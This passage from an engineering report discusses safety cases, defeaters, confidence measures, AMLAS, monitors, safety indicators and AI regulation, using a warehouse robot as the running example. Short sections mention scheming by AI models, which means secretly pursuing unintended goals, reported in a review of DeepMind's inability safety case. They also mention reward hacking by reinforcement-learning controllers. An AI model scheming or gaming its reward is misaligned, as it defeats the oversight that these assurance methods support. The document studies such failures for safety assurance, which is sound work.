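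Claim C is also the one most likely to be false. Testers can count encounters to support A and B, but the evidence for C is mainly that nobody has found a serious shared cause. The calculation also has no margin, because 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 is exactly the target. If a reviewer rejects C, A and B support only the conclusion that the robot fails in at most one encounter in 10,000, which is the limit for the scanner alone and 1,000 times the target.

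Claim C is a side claim in CAE, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they often leave side claims out of an outline to keep it short. A reviewer of such an outline for the robot would see two well-supported claims and might overlook claim C, the weakest part of the argument.

Engineers could allow for shared failures by requiring the scanner to fail at most once in 100,000 encounters. Independent failures would then account for a tenth of the target, and Claim C could allow shared causes to account for the rest, up to 9 encounters in 100 million. The claim would be more realistic but still hard to prove.

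### Searching for defeaters

People who write a safety case usually want approval for their system, so they tend to look for evidence that supports it. UL 4600 also lets them decide what "safe" means for their product, within its requirements. To counter this confirmation bias, Bloomfield and Rushby propose deliberately searching for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an argument. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe.

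A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the claim, which may still be true. A search might find these defeaters in the robot's case:

| Defeater | Effect | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks wrapped in clear plastic can hide people from the camera and distort the scanner's readings | Rebuts claim C | Ban plastic wrapping near the aisles, or test both channels with it |
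| All the test encounters took place by day | Undercuts the evidence for claim A | Test at night, or restrict the robot to day shifts |
| Staff have begun to step in front of the robot to make it stop | Rebuts the assumed 10 encounters an hour | Count encounters again and retrain staff |

Each response to a defeater changes the design, the evidence or the claim, so the safety case grows as engineers continue to search for defeaters. If they cannot remove one, they can treat it as a residual doubt, but they have to assess the risk and explain why it is acceptable.

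*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows how a developer can find defeaters without dealing with them. The 2026 review examined Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model lacked the abilities needed to scheme, that is, to secretly pursue goals its developers did not intend. The company identified defeaters and called them important, but said the safety case would hold in the near future. It neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The review suggests that reviewers pick out the weakest parts of a case before they read the developer's assessment, to reduce bias in their review.

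### How much confidence the evidence justifies

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple measure of confidence called Baconian probability, which counts resolved defeaters. A case scores 9|10 if its authors have resolved nine of ten. But the score treats all defeaters alike. If the unresolved one is the plastic wrapping, the robot's case fails despite its 9|10. Authors could also raise the score by adding trivial defeaters that are easy to resolve.

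Confirmation measures quantify how strongly evidence supports a claim. One compares the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true with the probability if it is false. Suppose the robot's network misses either 1 person in 10,000, which satisfies claim A, or 1 in 500, which violates it. The better network would pass the test of 3,700 encounters 69% of the time and the worse one 0.06% of the time. A pass is therefore strong evidence for claim A, because it is over 1,000 times as likely with the better network.

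Suppose the developers also submit a certificate that they followed their coding rules. If 95% of teams with a good network and 90% of teams with a bad network would have this certificate, it hardly helps to tell good networks from bad ones.

The same reasoning explains why safety cases are often criticized for listing activities instead of showing that the system is safe. A dangerous robot may be nearly as likely as a safe one to have a long record of workshops, audits and training courses. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that evidence should establish something useful about the system, not just that somebody performed an activity.

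Surve and colleagues illustrate the difference with an audit of an invented fleet of autonomous vehicles. In the audit, 89.9% of items conformed to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Only 34.3% of the conforming items reached the "high assurance" category, and this share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% under other definitions of the category. The figures depend on how the fleet was constructed, but they show that an organisation can meet nearly all of a management standard's requirements even when its supporting practices are weak.

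Evidence from tests can be weak too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports the result of applying confirmation measures to the DeepMind case. The tests used stand-ins for real tasks and only weakly supported the claims that the model's stealth and situational awareness were too limited to matter in deployment.

Assessors can rarely combine these judgments into one figure for the whole case, because they would need to know how their doubts about the individual claims overlap. Suppose a case needs 20 claims to be true and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the assessor should be only 36% sure that all 20 are true. If they are not, the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, depending on the overlap.

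Researchers are still working on how to quantify confidence in assurance arguments, as in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026). Bloomfield and Rushby argue instead that no single measurement can express confidence, a view that *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) restates. They propose that assessors judge separately whether the argument is sound, whether its authors have dealt with the defeaters, and whether the residual doubts are acceptable.

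Whether a doubt is acceptable depends on what it is about. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses a claim that monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within one day. Doubt about whether a few detections might come slightly late could be acceptable, but doubt about whether the monitoring detects such attacks at all would be much more serious. Practitioners have to set the threshold for each system, so the judgment is still subjective, although this approach makes it visible.

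### Building the case for the learned component with AMLAS

Claim A needs more support than one successful test, because a reviewer will ask where the test encounters came from and whether the network runs the same way on the robot. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), developed at the University of York, is a method for answering such questions while the network is being built. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and fills in part of a GSN template, and together the parts form a safety case for the learned component.

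The example is a network that detects stop signs for a car. In the first stage, engineers derive the network's safety requirements from the needs of the whole car. The network must detect a sign within 80 m in 95% of images, falsely report a sign in fewer than 1% of images, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

The second stage translates these into terms developers can use in training and testing. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score accounts for missed signs, false detections and position errors. They also require the network to maintain the score in varying rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

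The translation can lose part of the original requirement. A network that finds 90% of the signs and never reports a false one can score 0.90, yet it misses twice as many signs as the first requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues call for a justification that the threshold satisfies all three requirements. In this example, the safest solution would be to also test the 95% limit directly.

At the data stage, engineers check that the images are relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced between types of sign, and complete enough to cover the expected conditions. In the example, the developers have to remove foreign signs from pictures taken in Germany because the car will drive in Britain. They also add synthetic images because too few of their images show heavy rain.

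Completeness is the hardest of the four. The listed conditions produce up to 1,728 combinations, such as heavy rain with light fog and a half-hidden sign. By the zero-failure rule, showing a 95% detection rate in one combination takes 59 independent images without a miss. Testing every combination separately would take about 100,000 images, even for a network that never failed.

At the fourth stage, developers train and select a network, and at the fifth, a separate team verifies it with difficult images that the developers have not seen. At the last stage, engineers record their assumptions about the car's hardware and software and test the network on that system. The network's outputs can change there, for example because the car's computer may store the parameters less precisely.

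Other teams have applied AMLAS to pedestrian detection, wildfire alerts and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. These studies show that engineers can follow the method, but there is little evidence yet about how well it exposes unsafe networks. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to choose precise safety metrics and how to justify the data requirements.

### Controllers that learn by trial and error

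AMLAS was designed for networks that learn from labelled examples. A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples, because it creates its own data by acting and receiving rewards. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. The four data properties still apply, but mainly to the simulator, which must, for example, reproduce real movements accurately and cover the situations the robot will meet.

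In the AMLAS-RL method, verifiers also look for reward hacking, in which a controller earns a high reward through unwanted behavior. For example, a delivery robot might learn to always drive in reverse, which could damage its load.

The method was demonstrated on a simulated delivery vehicle with three requirements. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The verifiers ran 500 missions from random positions and another 250 that started near the obstacle.

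| Measure | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle met its requirements in general but failed two of them near the obstacle, and they recommend returning to the planning stage. These failures show the value of having a separate team look for difficult situations.

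But the results also show how evidence can be too weak to support a claim. With 500 missions, a measured success rate of 60.8% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true rate could be below 60%. The second requirement limits the time each mission spends in unsafe zones, but the table gives only an average. An average of 23.5 steps proves that some missions exceeded the limit, but some could also have exceeded it where the average was 15.5.

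### Templates for monitors and language models

A safety case for one component leaves out the system around it. The Adelard templates cover more of the system, including its requirements, hazard analysis, sensors, monitor and later changes. They are outlines with explanations, likely defeaters and suggested evidence. Engineers still have to adapt the reasoning to their own system.

The monitor template has three guards, which check the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. In the warehouse, these could be a light meter, a self-test of the scanner, and the controller that brakes when something is too close. The template includes a side claim that the guards work properly in combination. This matters because each guard could pass its own tests even though none of them can detect a particular hazard, such as a wet floor.

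Systems built on language models need different claims again. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and that there may be no correct answer to test against. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence used in safety cases for such systems, and combine them into four reusable patterns, which cover abilities discovered through testing, comparisons with an existing system, repeated updates, and decisions based on a risk threshold.

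The comparison pattern would suit the office agent, because engineers can test whether it makes more improper payments than the clerks who previously did the work. However, Lee and colleagues note that many of the systems used as baselines never received formal certification, so performing no worse than the baseline does not by itself show that a system is safe.

### Assuring the model or the system around it

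AMLAS concentrates on the learned component, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby would rely mainly on the rest of the system for safety. Their "dependability perspective" requires engineers to have a nearly complete understanding of any component on which safety depends. Because engineers cannot understand a large neural network that well, they should trust it as little as possible and guard it with simpler components, preferably in several layers.

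In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue for pursuing "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They consider aligning opaque models intractable. In their view, language models have a huge number of rare defects, so further training cannot make them dependable.

Paterson and colleagues agree that safety is a property of the whole system, but they think using machine learning successfully in safety-related tasks depends on assuring the learned component before deployment. The main argument for this view is that a simple guard often cannot provide enough protection. Bloomfield and Rushby partly accept this argument. A guard for a self-driving car usually has to recognise other road users, so it may need machine learning itself, and they recommend making it as different as possible from the main system.

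How much each side's argument applies depends on the design, as the robot example shows. If the scanner alone could meet the limit of one failure in 10 million encounters, the safety case would need no claim about the network. If the scanner may fail once in 10,000 encounters, the network has to reduce the failure rate by the remaining factor of 1,000. If engineers removed the scanner so that the robot could drive close to pallets, the network would have to meet the whole limit alone, which no practical test could confirm.

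The dependability view is therefore the better starting point, because every improvement in the guard reduces what engineers have to prove about the network. They still have to assure the network if they count on it for part of the target. They can do this without fully understanding it, because tests can check a limit of one miss in 1,000 if they resemble real use.

The office agent is a harder case, because no conventional rule can recognise a false invoice from a registered supplier. Engineers have to rely on a language model or a person to catch it, or lower the payment limit so that a mistake costs less.

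### Which evidence a change invalidates

A safety case describes the system and its surroundings at one point in time. The robot's case can become invalid when engineers retrain the network, a supplier updates software, or the warehouse gradually changes while the robot stays the same.

To decide what to redo after a change, engineers find each assumption and piece of evidence that depends on what changed, then follow the argument up to the claims these support. Links in the safety case make this search much faster, but engineers also have to look for new hazards that the old case does not cover.

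| Change | Claims to review | Work to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the network | A and C | Test the network again, alone and together with the scanner |
| A new library stores the network's parameters less precisely | A and C | Repeat the network's tests on the robot's own computer and check for new shared failures |
| The supplier updates the scanner's software | B and C | Repeat the scanner's tests and check for code it now shares with the network |
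| Goods start to arrive in clear plastic | A, B and C | Stage encounters with people behind plastic |
| Traffic doubles to 20 encounters an hour | The top claim | Recalculate the injury rate, which is now twice the tolerable rate |

The joint test is necessary because the scanner may catch a smaller share of the retrained network's mistakes. The evidence for the scanner alone remains valid unless retraining changes the encounters.

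Repeated retraining also makes the tests less reliable, because each new version is another chance to pass by luck. A network right at the limit of one miss in 1,000 has about a 2.5% chance of passing the test of 3,700 encounters. If developers submit 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Developers should limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter, and collect new encounters so that they do not gradually fit the network to the old ones.

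Using a system can also reveal a hazard that the original analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In use, it could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue. The people responsible for the system had to revise the hazard analysis, because a test that counted only correct classifications would not have detected the problem.

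The owner of the office agent may not control changes to its language model. Lee and colleagues warn that providers can update a model without notice. If the provider allows it, the owner can stay on the current version until the new one has been tested. Otherwise, the safety case should rely on rules outside the model, such as the list of registered accounts, because these rules still work after an update.

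### Safety performance indicators

Engineers know when they have retrained a network, but they may not notice when more people start using an aisle. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), measurements taken during operation to check that the safety case is still valid. Each SPI has a threshold, and crossing it requires action. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) finds that published examples often don't state how an SPI contributes to safety, and proposes a pattern for including that reasoning in the safety case.

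| Indicator for the robot | Threshold | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per hour | 10 | The step from failures per encounter to injuries per hour |
| Braking rate in a daily test | 1.5 m/s² | The stopping distance behind claim B |
| People the network misses and the scanner detects | 30 a week for the whole fleet | Claim A |
| Encounters in which both channels respond late | 1 | Claim C |

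The third threshold is for an illustrative fleet of 20 robots that each work 100 hours a week and together have 20,000 encounters a week. A network at the limit would miss about 20 people a week. If misses are independent, that count would exceed 30 by chance about once every 74 weeks. If the miss rate doubled, the count would have about a 94% chance of exceeding 30 in the first week. A technician has to look at the images from each scanner stop because the scanner cannot tell people from pallets.

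Counting dangerous failures would reveal a problem too slowly. At the target rate, this fleet would have one about every 500 weeks, or nearly ten years, and even a tenfold increase would probably go unnoticed for months. Safety performance indicators (SPIs) are most useful when they check the safety argument's assumptions and smaller claims, because these can visibly fail before anyone is hurt.

An indicator can stop working too. If a software fault prevents the robots from recording scanner stops, the number of recorded misses falls to zero and the network appears to have improved. Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the SPIs with "meta-SPIs". For the robots, a technician could stage one miss each week and check that it appears in the records.

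### Releasing an update in stages

Staged release limits the harm from a mistake that the tests did not reveal. Engineers can first run the new network on recorded encounters, then in shadow mode, where it receives live images while the old network still controls the robot. After that, one or two robots use it in a quiet aisle, and the rest of the fleet receives it only if the SPIs stay within their thresholds.

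In shadow mode, the fleet could collect 3,700 encounters in less than two days. But the new network's commands have no effect in this mode, so engineers cannot see what happens when it chooses a different route or speed. The trial with a few robots is meant to reveal such effects. Two robots would have about 2,000 encounters a week, enough to find frequent problems but far too few to confirm the target of one failure in 10 million.

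If an indicator crosses its threshold, engineers may be able to roll back to the previous version. They should do this while the robot is stopped in a safe place, and restore a combination of software that they have tested. For example, if they updated the network and the scanner's software together, restoring only the old network could produce a combination that nobody has assessed.

Rollback also works only if the update caused the problem. If the network misses more people because goods now arrive in clear plastic, the previous version will probably miss them too. The robots should then slow down or stay out of the affected aisles until engineers have new evidence.

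### ARC-2 and drift from the certified state

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a method for deciding what to do as a system moves away from the state in which someone approved it. They represent the approved state as a region B, because some variation is acceptable. If S(t) is the state at time t, the system's distance from the region is

Δ(t) = inf ‖S(t) − b‖, over all b in B.

The system's distance to the nearest approved state is zero anywhere inside the approved region. In practice, operators can't measure this distance as a single number, so they track indicators in four groups: the model itself, its abilities, its performance at work and its environment.

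If one of the first three drifts too far, the problem lies in the system, so operators narrow what it may do, test it again and, if necessary, suspend it. If the environment drifts, the system may be working exactly as before, but its approval no longer fits the environment it operates in. Eide and Holt therefore call for new certification or a revised operational design domain, without automatically reducing the system's authority.

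This distinction helps engineers find the right repair, but it is too lenient about how the system may operate until the repair is finished. If traffic in the warehouse gradually rises from 10 to 20 encounters an hour, the robot is outside its safety case even though the robot itself has not changed. It should slow down or do less work during the review. ARC-2 does require an immediate response if a system suddenly leaves its permitted conditions, for example when a door opens into an area that nobody has cleared.

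Eide and Holt also base a system's authority on its worst confirmed performance instead of its average. A system that usually scores 0.85 out of 1 but once fell to 0.20 may be more dangerous than one that always scores 0.60. A faulty sensor can produce a false low score, so a single bad reading does not count until operators confirm it. Collisions and excessive force trigger an immediate response. When the system is recertified, any confirmed failure that led to the review becomes a compulsory test, so a retrained network cannot pass on easier scenarios alone.

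The method has not been tested on real or simulated operating data. Eide and Holt have no validated thresholds and do not specify how to combine different measurements into a distance. Operators would have to derive the thresholds from their own safety cases, as with the robot's limit of 30 misses a week.

ARC-2 makes it easier to restrict a system than to expand what it may do. Confirmed drift triggers restrictions automatically, while better performance only makes the system eligible for human review. A higher score may be misleading, for example if the robot has recently had easier work. After a suspension, a person first confirms each important action, and then the system works under full supervision. It regains its authority only after an audit has established the cause and confirmed the repair. Eide and Holt want these steps to be clear from the start, because operators who expect a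 suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems.

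## Meeting standards and obtaining approval

A safety case has to convince somebody outside the project, such as a customer, an independent assessor or a government authority, who will compare it with published documents. A few of these are laws, but most are standards. Committees of engineers write the standards, and companies may ignore them unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. In the EU, authorities presume that a product following an officially recognised "harmonised" standard meets the matching legal requirement, which gives companies a reason to follow the standard even when it is voluntary.

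For learned components, many of the relevant documents are still drafts.

### Industrial plant and machinery

IEC 61508 applies to all industries, but *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) notes that engineers have little guidance on specifying, designing and verifying safe AI systems. The standard's 2010 edition lists AI in its table of software design techniques only for correcting faults, and recommends against it from SIL 2 upwards.

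The standard's rules on architecture limit the SIL that can be claimed for hardware, based on how many faults it can tolerate and what share of its failures are harmless or detected. For example, if that share is between 60% and 90% for a complex device such as a processor, a single device can support at most SIL 1 and a redundant pair at most SIL 2. These rules cover hardware failures but not the mistakes that two copies of the same neural network would share.

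TR 5469, with its usage levels and technology classes, was meant to fill the gap for AI. It is a technical report, which contains information but no requirements, so a company cannot strictly comply with it. Its successor, TS 22440, will be a technical specification, which can contain requirements. According to the German standards body DIN, its scope covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI tools for developing safety functions. The robot's scanner belongs to the second group. Engineers are meant to use the specification alongside the functional safety standard for their industry, so it will not replace IEC 61508.

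None of this is binding yet. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The catalogue entries for Part 1 (requirements) and Part 2 (guidance) show only that ISO/IEC registered the projects in May 2024.

Railways are at a similar stage. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) is a draft amendment that would add guidance on machine learning to the European standard for railway software, with publication planned for April 2027.

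### Road vehicles

Carmakers have more published documents to work with, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

| Document | What it covers | What it asks of the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctions | Independence between parts that share an ASIL, and protection against one part disturbing another |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a function's limitations or foreseeable misuse | Changes that reduce the risk, such as better sensors or a narrower domain |
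| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety-related AI in production vehicles | Architectural measures chosen together with the AI technology and the development process |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous product | No particular structure, but an argument that the chosen one is safe enough |

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) connects earlier road-vehicle safety standards, including ISO 26262, to machine learning. Like ISO 26262, it addresses systematic errors and random hardware errors, but it also covers "output insufficiencies", which include wrong answers from a network working exactly as built. Clause 10 gives examples of architectural and development measures, and another clause discusses how to combine numerical targets and qualitative arguments in a safety case. The document covers only the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning, not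 the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, and it gives no guidelines for AI-based software tools.

ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a format for publishing quickly before a full standard exists. ISO changed its status to "to be revised" on 10 February 2026. Two preliminary projects for a two-part successor are marked as abandoned, but the committee may have continued the revision under another number.

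All four documents are voluntary in themselves. In Europe an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. In both places, following the ISO standards is mainly a way to persuade customers, authorities and courts that the developers were careful. SAE International (2026) has since published J3321, an information report on verifying AI components, but it contains no mandatory requirements.

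### Europe's plans for aviation

Aviation regulators have gone furthest in working out what evidence they want from a network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now turning its general guidance into rules. EASA (2026) classifies AI by how much it takes over from people. Level 0 AI processes information with no link to a decision, Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI can act by itself under human oversight, and Level 3 AI may operate with little or no human intervention.

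On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and that EASA planned a second one for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency was still moving toward these requirements in September 2026. The proposal is not binding, but it shows applicants what to prepare for.

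EASA's concept papers are further from being law. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, Level 3 AI, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge.

Architecture matters mainly in the part of the framework called AI safety risk mitigation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that when developers cannot fully understand a model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. The agency is exploring runtime monitors, among other methods, as acceptable evidence.

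According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the paper's opening chapters, Issue 03 uses this part of the framework to manage automation that has little or no direct human oversight. One idea is an independent "operational oversight system" that monitors the automation in place of a person. Engineers would then have to show that this system can recognise the network's mistakes, which is as hard as it was for the perception monitors.

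The same post describes a proposal to reward a "net safety benefit". If an AI function makes flying safer overall, its required assurance level could fall by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a minimum. EASA would leave the decision to a special board. The proposal is attractive because refusing a useful warning system can also lead to deaths, but a lower level means less rigorous evidence about the function, including the evidence for its benefit.

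### The draft standard ED-324

ED-324, also called ARP6983, is supposed to provide the detailed method for aviation. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing it together. It adds a second V to the usual V-shaped development process, and engineers call the result a W. The first V covers data, training and tests of the trained model. The second covers putting the model on the aircraft's computer and checking that it still performs as it did in training.

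The first issue of the standard will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on an August 2025 draft. The draft covers functions up to DAL C, which excludes the two strictest levels, A and B. It also excludes information security and human factors.

*Safety Engineering of AI-Based System Architectures* describes a deployed model as "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, as if it were ordinary software. But it also treats safety in machine learning as performance at agreed thresholds, with some errors accepted. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model stays within its permitted error rate. Whether a model qualifies then depends on who sets that rate and how they test the model against it.

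An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish the document in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on the changes that reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap keeps existing methods wherever they work, starts with less critical functions, and limits the first approvals to networks that do not change in service. When a project needs a new method, the FAA and the company agree on it in an "issue paper" written for that project.

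Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example from Collins Aerospace, a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a slow conventional calculation with a small neural network and submitted a description of the network's design, operational design domain, training data and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper on how the company could show compliance. The function is at DAL D, the lowest level with assurance requirements, and the network had to meet all the requirements for that level.

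The example was chosen to be easy, because a poor recommendation wastes fuel or time and the pilot can ignore it. It showed that a network can fit into the existing process, but it is little evidence that the same is true of a network whose mistake could kill someone.

The FAA also has doubts about ED-324. It thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished one. In meetings with industry, it has listed six things that applicants should specify and measure:

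- how closely the outputs match the expected answers in the data
- what the model does inside and outside its operational design domain
- the expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in that estimate
- how much a small change in the input changes the output
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

These questions are useful for any learned component, and they would expose a network that was developed through an orderly process but performs badly. But they set no numerical limits. They also miss some problems that a process standard can catch, such as test images in the training data that make the results look better than they are.

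The FAA and EASA are trying to avoid separate systems. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reports that their leaders will regularly review progress on certification and on flight-deck automation.

### EU law

The EU's AI Act is legally binding, and Article 15 is the part closest to safety engineering. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but gives no figure for "appropriate". Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The Act therefore recognises the structures in earlier sections without requiring any of them.

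Most high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Council gave its final approval to simplified rules in June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as safety components of power and water supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
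| AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 requires future aviation rules to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, which is why EASA wrote NPA 2025-07. The Act treats cars similarly.

The Machinery Regulation affects the warehouse robot sooner. From 20 January 2027, it binds manufacturers who sell in the EU. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour or some autonomy, its control system must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space. This comes close to legally requiring a limiter. An outside body must also assess any safety function that relies on self-evolving behaviour from machine learning.

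A network that stops learning before delivery does not obviously "evolve", although its behaviour came from machine learning, so the robot's maker may be unsure whether the wording covers it. This matters less if the scanner provides the safety function. If the network alone detected people and commanded the brakes, a cautious maker would plan for an outside assessment. The maker should also check which machinery duties still come from the amended AI Act itself, since the original text overlapped with machinery law.

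### One design under two sets of rules

Applying these regimes to the same design shows how they differ in practice. In this design, a neural network controls a machine, and a conventional monitor can hand control to a simple backup. The warehouse robot with its scanner and brakes is one example. Another would be an aircraft steered by a neural network, where a loss of control would be catastrophic, so the whole function would need DAL A.

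| | Robot, under IEC 61508 and TR 5469 | Aircraft, under EASA's guidance and draft ED-324 |
|---|---|---|
| Part with the strictest level | Scanner and brake controller, at SIL 2 | Monitor and backup, at DAL A |
| Level of the network | None, if the safety case doesn't count on it | DAL C at the lowest |
| Evidence about the network | It cannot disable the scanner, and its developers can make a case for class II | Data quality, performance on independent tests, robustness, limits on errors with new inputs, and unchanged behaviour on the aircraft's computer |
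| Effect of weak evidence about the network | The scanner can still meet the safety target, but the class II case is harder to make | The applicant misses the objectives for DAL C, however good the monitor is |

The robot's SIL 2 comes from its illustrative limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If the safety case doesn't rely on the network, the scanner has to meet that limit alone.

Even with a good monitor, the aircraft's network must still be assured. Under the rule that Fenn and colleagues describe, the guarded function can drop from DAL A only as far as DAL C, which is also the highest level that EASA will initially accept for a learned component. The design therefore just meets EASA's limit, provided that the monitor satisfies the rule's demanding conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that neither EASA nor the FAA lowers a network's level merely because it is one part of a larger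 system; designers have to justify the reduction through independence.

Aviation's approach is stricter than the idea behind ASTM F3269, which relies on the verified monitor and backup. The industrial approach seems better for a robot that can stop safely, because most of the effort goes to the part that engineers can verify. Asking for evidence about both parts is reasonable for an aircraft with no safe way to stop, because a monitor rarely catches everything.

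### What the documents leave open

The laws cover systems that keep learning during operation, but the standards and early approvals exclude or restrict them. Article 15 requires providers of such systems to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training, and the Machinery Regulation mentions self-evolving behaviour. ED-324 and the FAA's first approvals exclude these systems, and TR 5469 allows them only where the AI cannot affect a safety function. A manufacturer could therefore have a legal duty to make a learning system safe but no accepted engineering method for doing so.

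There is a similar gap for reinforcement learning, even when the network stops learning before use. Many of the controllers in earlier sections learned this way. In aviation, the first issue of ED-324 does not cover them, and EASA has only begun to explore them in a concept paper.

General-purpose models are even harder to fit into these standards. The blog post on Issue 03 reports that EASA includes large language models in its scope, with strict limits on how critical their task may be. ISO/PAS 8800 offers principles but little detail that would help with a model that has billions of parameters and was trained by another company. Most of these documents do not cover the office agent that pays suppliers, because a wrong payment is not a physical injury and paying invoices is not among the AI Act's listed high-risk uses. The agent's owner has to decide what protection is enough.

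The largest gap is the lack of acceptance thresholds. IEC 61508 gives failure rates for hardware but none for software. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires appropriate accuracy, UL 4600 lets developers define acceptable risk within its requirements, and the FAA lists quantities without setting limits for them. No single figure could suit every system, because a network's tolerable miss rate depends on how often people cross the system's path and what else protects them. But assessors still need an agreed method for deriving and checking the figure.

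### Whether to wait for binding rules

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, warn that if the FAA and EASA do not agree, companies may have to certify each system twice, at a cost that could keep useful AI out of aircraft. This is a reason to settle common rules before many projects start under separate ones. Regulators' agreements with single applicants also tend not to be public, so outsiders cannot easily check whether two companies had to meet the same standard. And a regulator that has accepted a weak argument from one company will find it awkward to refuse a similar one from the next.

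Waiting for final rules is also a problem, because good rules depend on experience. EASA wants ED-324 to reflect lessons from certification projects already under way, and those projects have to proceed before the standard exists. EASA therefore allows early applications under special conditions, although it prefers to write general guidance first. ED-324 has already slipped by at least six months, and the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months. A company that waits for everything to be final may wait years, and people would miss out on any safety benefit in the meantime.

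Regulators can reasonably approve narrow uses now if the network stays fixed, its domain is small, and either a wrong output does little harm or a conventional guard meets the safety target without relying on the network. The altitude adviser and the robot with a scanner both meet these conditions. A network that would itself have to meet DAL A does not, and ED-324 would not change that even if it were published on time, because its first issue goes no higher than DAL C.

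Early approvals should also produce the evidence that the rules lack, by requiring operators to record the network's mistakes. When a pilot ignores a bad altitude recommendation or a scanner stops the robot in time, there is no accident or injury to investigate. If nobody records these mistakes, a system could operate safely for years without anyone learning how often the network was wrong.
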